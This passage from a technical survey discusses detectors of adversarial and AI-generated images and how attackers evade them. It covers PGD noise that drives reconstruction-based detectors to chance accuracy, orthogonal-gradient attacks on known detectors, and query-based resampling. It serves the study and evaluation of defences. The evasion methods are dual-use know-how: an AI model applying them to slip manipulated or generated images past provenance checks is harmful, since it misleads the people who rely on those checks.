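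$$\Delta(x)=\text{LPIPS}\big(x,\;D(E(x))\big)$$

An encoder E compresses the image and a decoder D reconstructs it. A small difference Δ between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the model generated the image. In DiffDefense, by contrast, a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is adversarial.

Wang and colleagues tested four detectors of generated images on their adversarial images. DIRE, which reconstructs an image with a full diffusion process, had an AUROC of 0.91 on both diffusion attacks, DiffAttack and Diff-PGD. Another detector reached 0.92 on DiffAttack but only 0.55 on Diff-PGD, and the other two scored between 0.40 and 0.58. The traces left by image generation can therefore make generative attacks easier to detect, but this depends heavily on the detector and the attack.

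A correct alarm from a detector that looks for traces of a generative model shows only that such a model made or edited the image. Someone who uses the same model as an attacker to remove a lamp post from a photograph may leave the same traces. To test whether a detector responds to the attack itself, researchers would need to compare adversarial images with harmless ones from the same generator.

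Attackers can also remove or disguise the traces. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on DIRE, AEROBLADE and a third reconstruction-based detector, LaRE², using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of four generators. PGD noise with a limit of 8/255 reduced the detectors' accuracy to nearly 0%, so they labelled almost all real images as generated and almost all generated images as real.

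When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to train the detector, average accuracy was 49–52%. That is no better than guessing, because half of the images were real. AEROBLADE scored exactly 50.00% in every combination, which suggests that it labelled every image the same way. It probably labelled them all "real", since noise tends to make an image harder to reconstruct, so every generated image would have escaped detection.

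Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, needed even less noise. They added it only to the generated images, to increase their reconstruction error. At 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC of AEROBLADE and two similar detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below. The noise also worked against detectors that used a different autoencoder, and it still worked after JPEG compression or blurring. The test used only 300 generated and 100 real images, but the effect appeared with all three detectors and all three generators.

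However, an attacker who adds noise to a natural-looking image to hide its origin may introduce a signal that other detectors can find. One of the detectors, RDD, has an optional second score that measures how well the diffusion model can denoise the image. This score became more useful as the noise grew, because the noise moved the image away from what the diffusion model had learned.

### Attackers who know the detector

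Most of these detectors are neural networks or simple formulas, so an attacker can calculate their gradients too. In the white-box test by Wang and colleagues, the attack maximises

$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,L\big(f_d(x'),y_d\big)$$

The first term increases the classifier's error. The second increases the error of the detector f_d, whose correct output y_d is "adversarial". The weight α balances the two. A detector that works only against attackers who ignore it provides little security once its design becomes known.

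In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) asked researchers to show, at a minimum, that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it. They also asked researchers to report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, and warned against relying on weak attacks or testing only on handwritten digits.

Bryniarski and colleagues (2022) strengthened the standard with *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. "Orthogonal" here means at right angles to another gradient. Suppose the classifier's loss has gradient (4, 3) and the detector's score has gradient (1, 0). A step along (4, 3) would increase both. Removing the part along the detector's gradient leaves (0, 3), and a small step in that direction still increases the classifier's loss but hardly changes the detector's score.

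Perturbation Forgery's detection performance depends heavily on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.90–0.92 against five attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. Zhou and colleagues later tested a detector they call PFD, which appears to be the same one, against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that was also designed with knowledge of the detector, and it detected 0.0% of the adversarial images.

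The perturbations in that test were extremely small, with an average L2 length of 0.072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value changes by about a third of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format might erase much of this change. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how often PFD detects the same attack without the evasion term, so the result doesn't separate the effect of knowing the detector from the effect of fainter noise.

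Attackers who can query the detector may not need its gradient, because they can generate several versions of a natural-looking image and discard those it flags. If the detector catches 64% of such images and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions escapes is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. The real chance may be lower, because versions of the same scene will often share the same traces.

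USAD, a detector from Zhou and colleagues, makes evasion harder by testing images in batches. It measures how widely the classifier's internal activations spread and how they react to random noise, then compares the batch with a set of clean images on both measures. It reshuffles the two sets many times to see how large a difference chance would produce, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per batch. Against PGD noise of 4/255 designed to evade it, USAD detected 81.8% of batches of 10 adversarial images and 99.8% of batches of 20. Against the informed Carlini–Wagner attack, it detected 44.8% of batches of 50.

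This advantage shrinks when most of the batch is clean. With ordinary PGD noise of 8/255, USAD detected 65.0% of batches of 50 with five adversarial images. In batches of 1,000 with ten adversarial images, it detected 6.7%, hardly above the false-alarm rate.

Harmless changes in the photographs can also raise an alarm. USAD's two component tests flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images of the same classes as CIFAR-10, instead of the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of these batches were flagged, the tests still detected over 99% of PGD batches, so the two kinds of change were easy to separate. Fog added by an attacker would be harder to separate from real fog.
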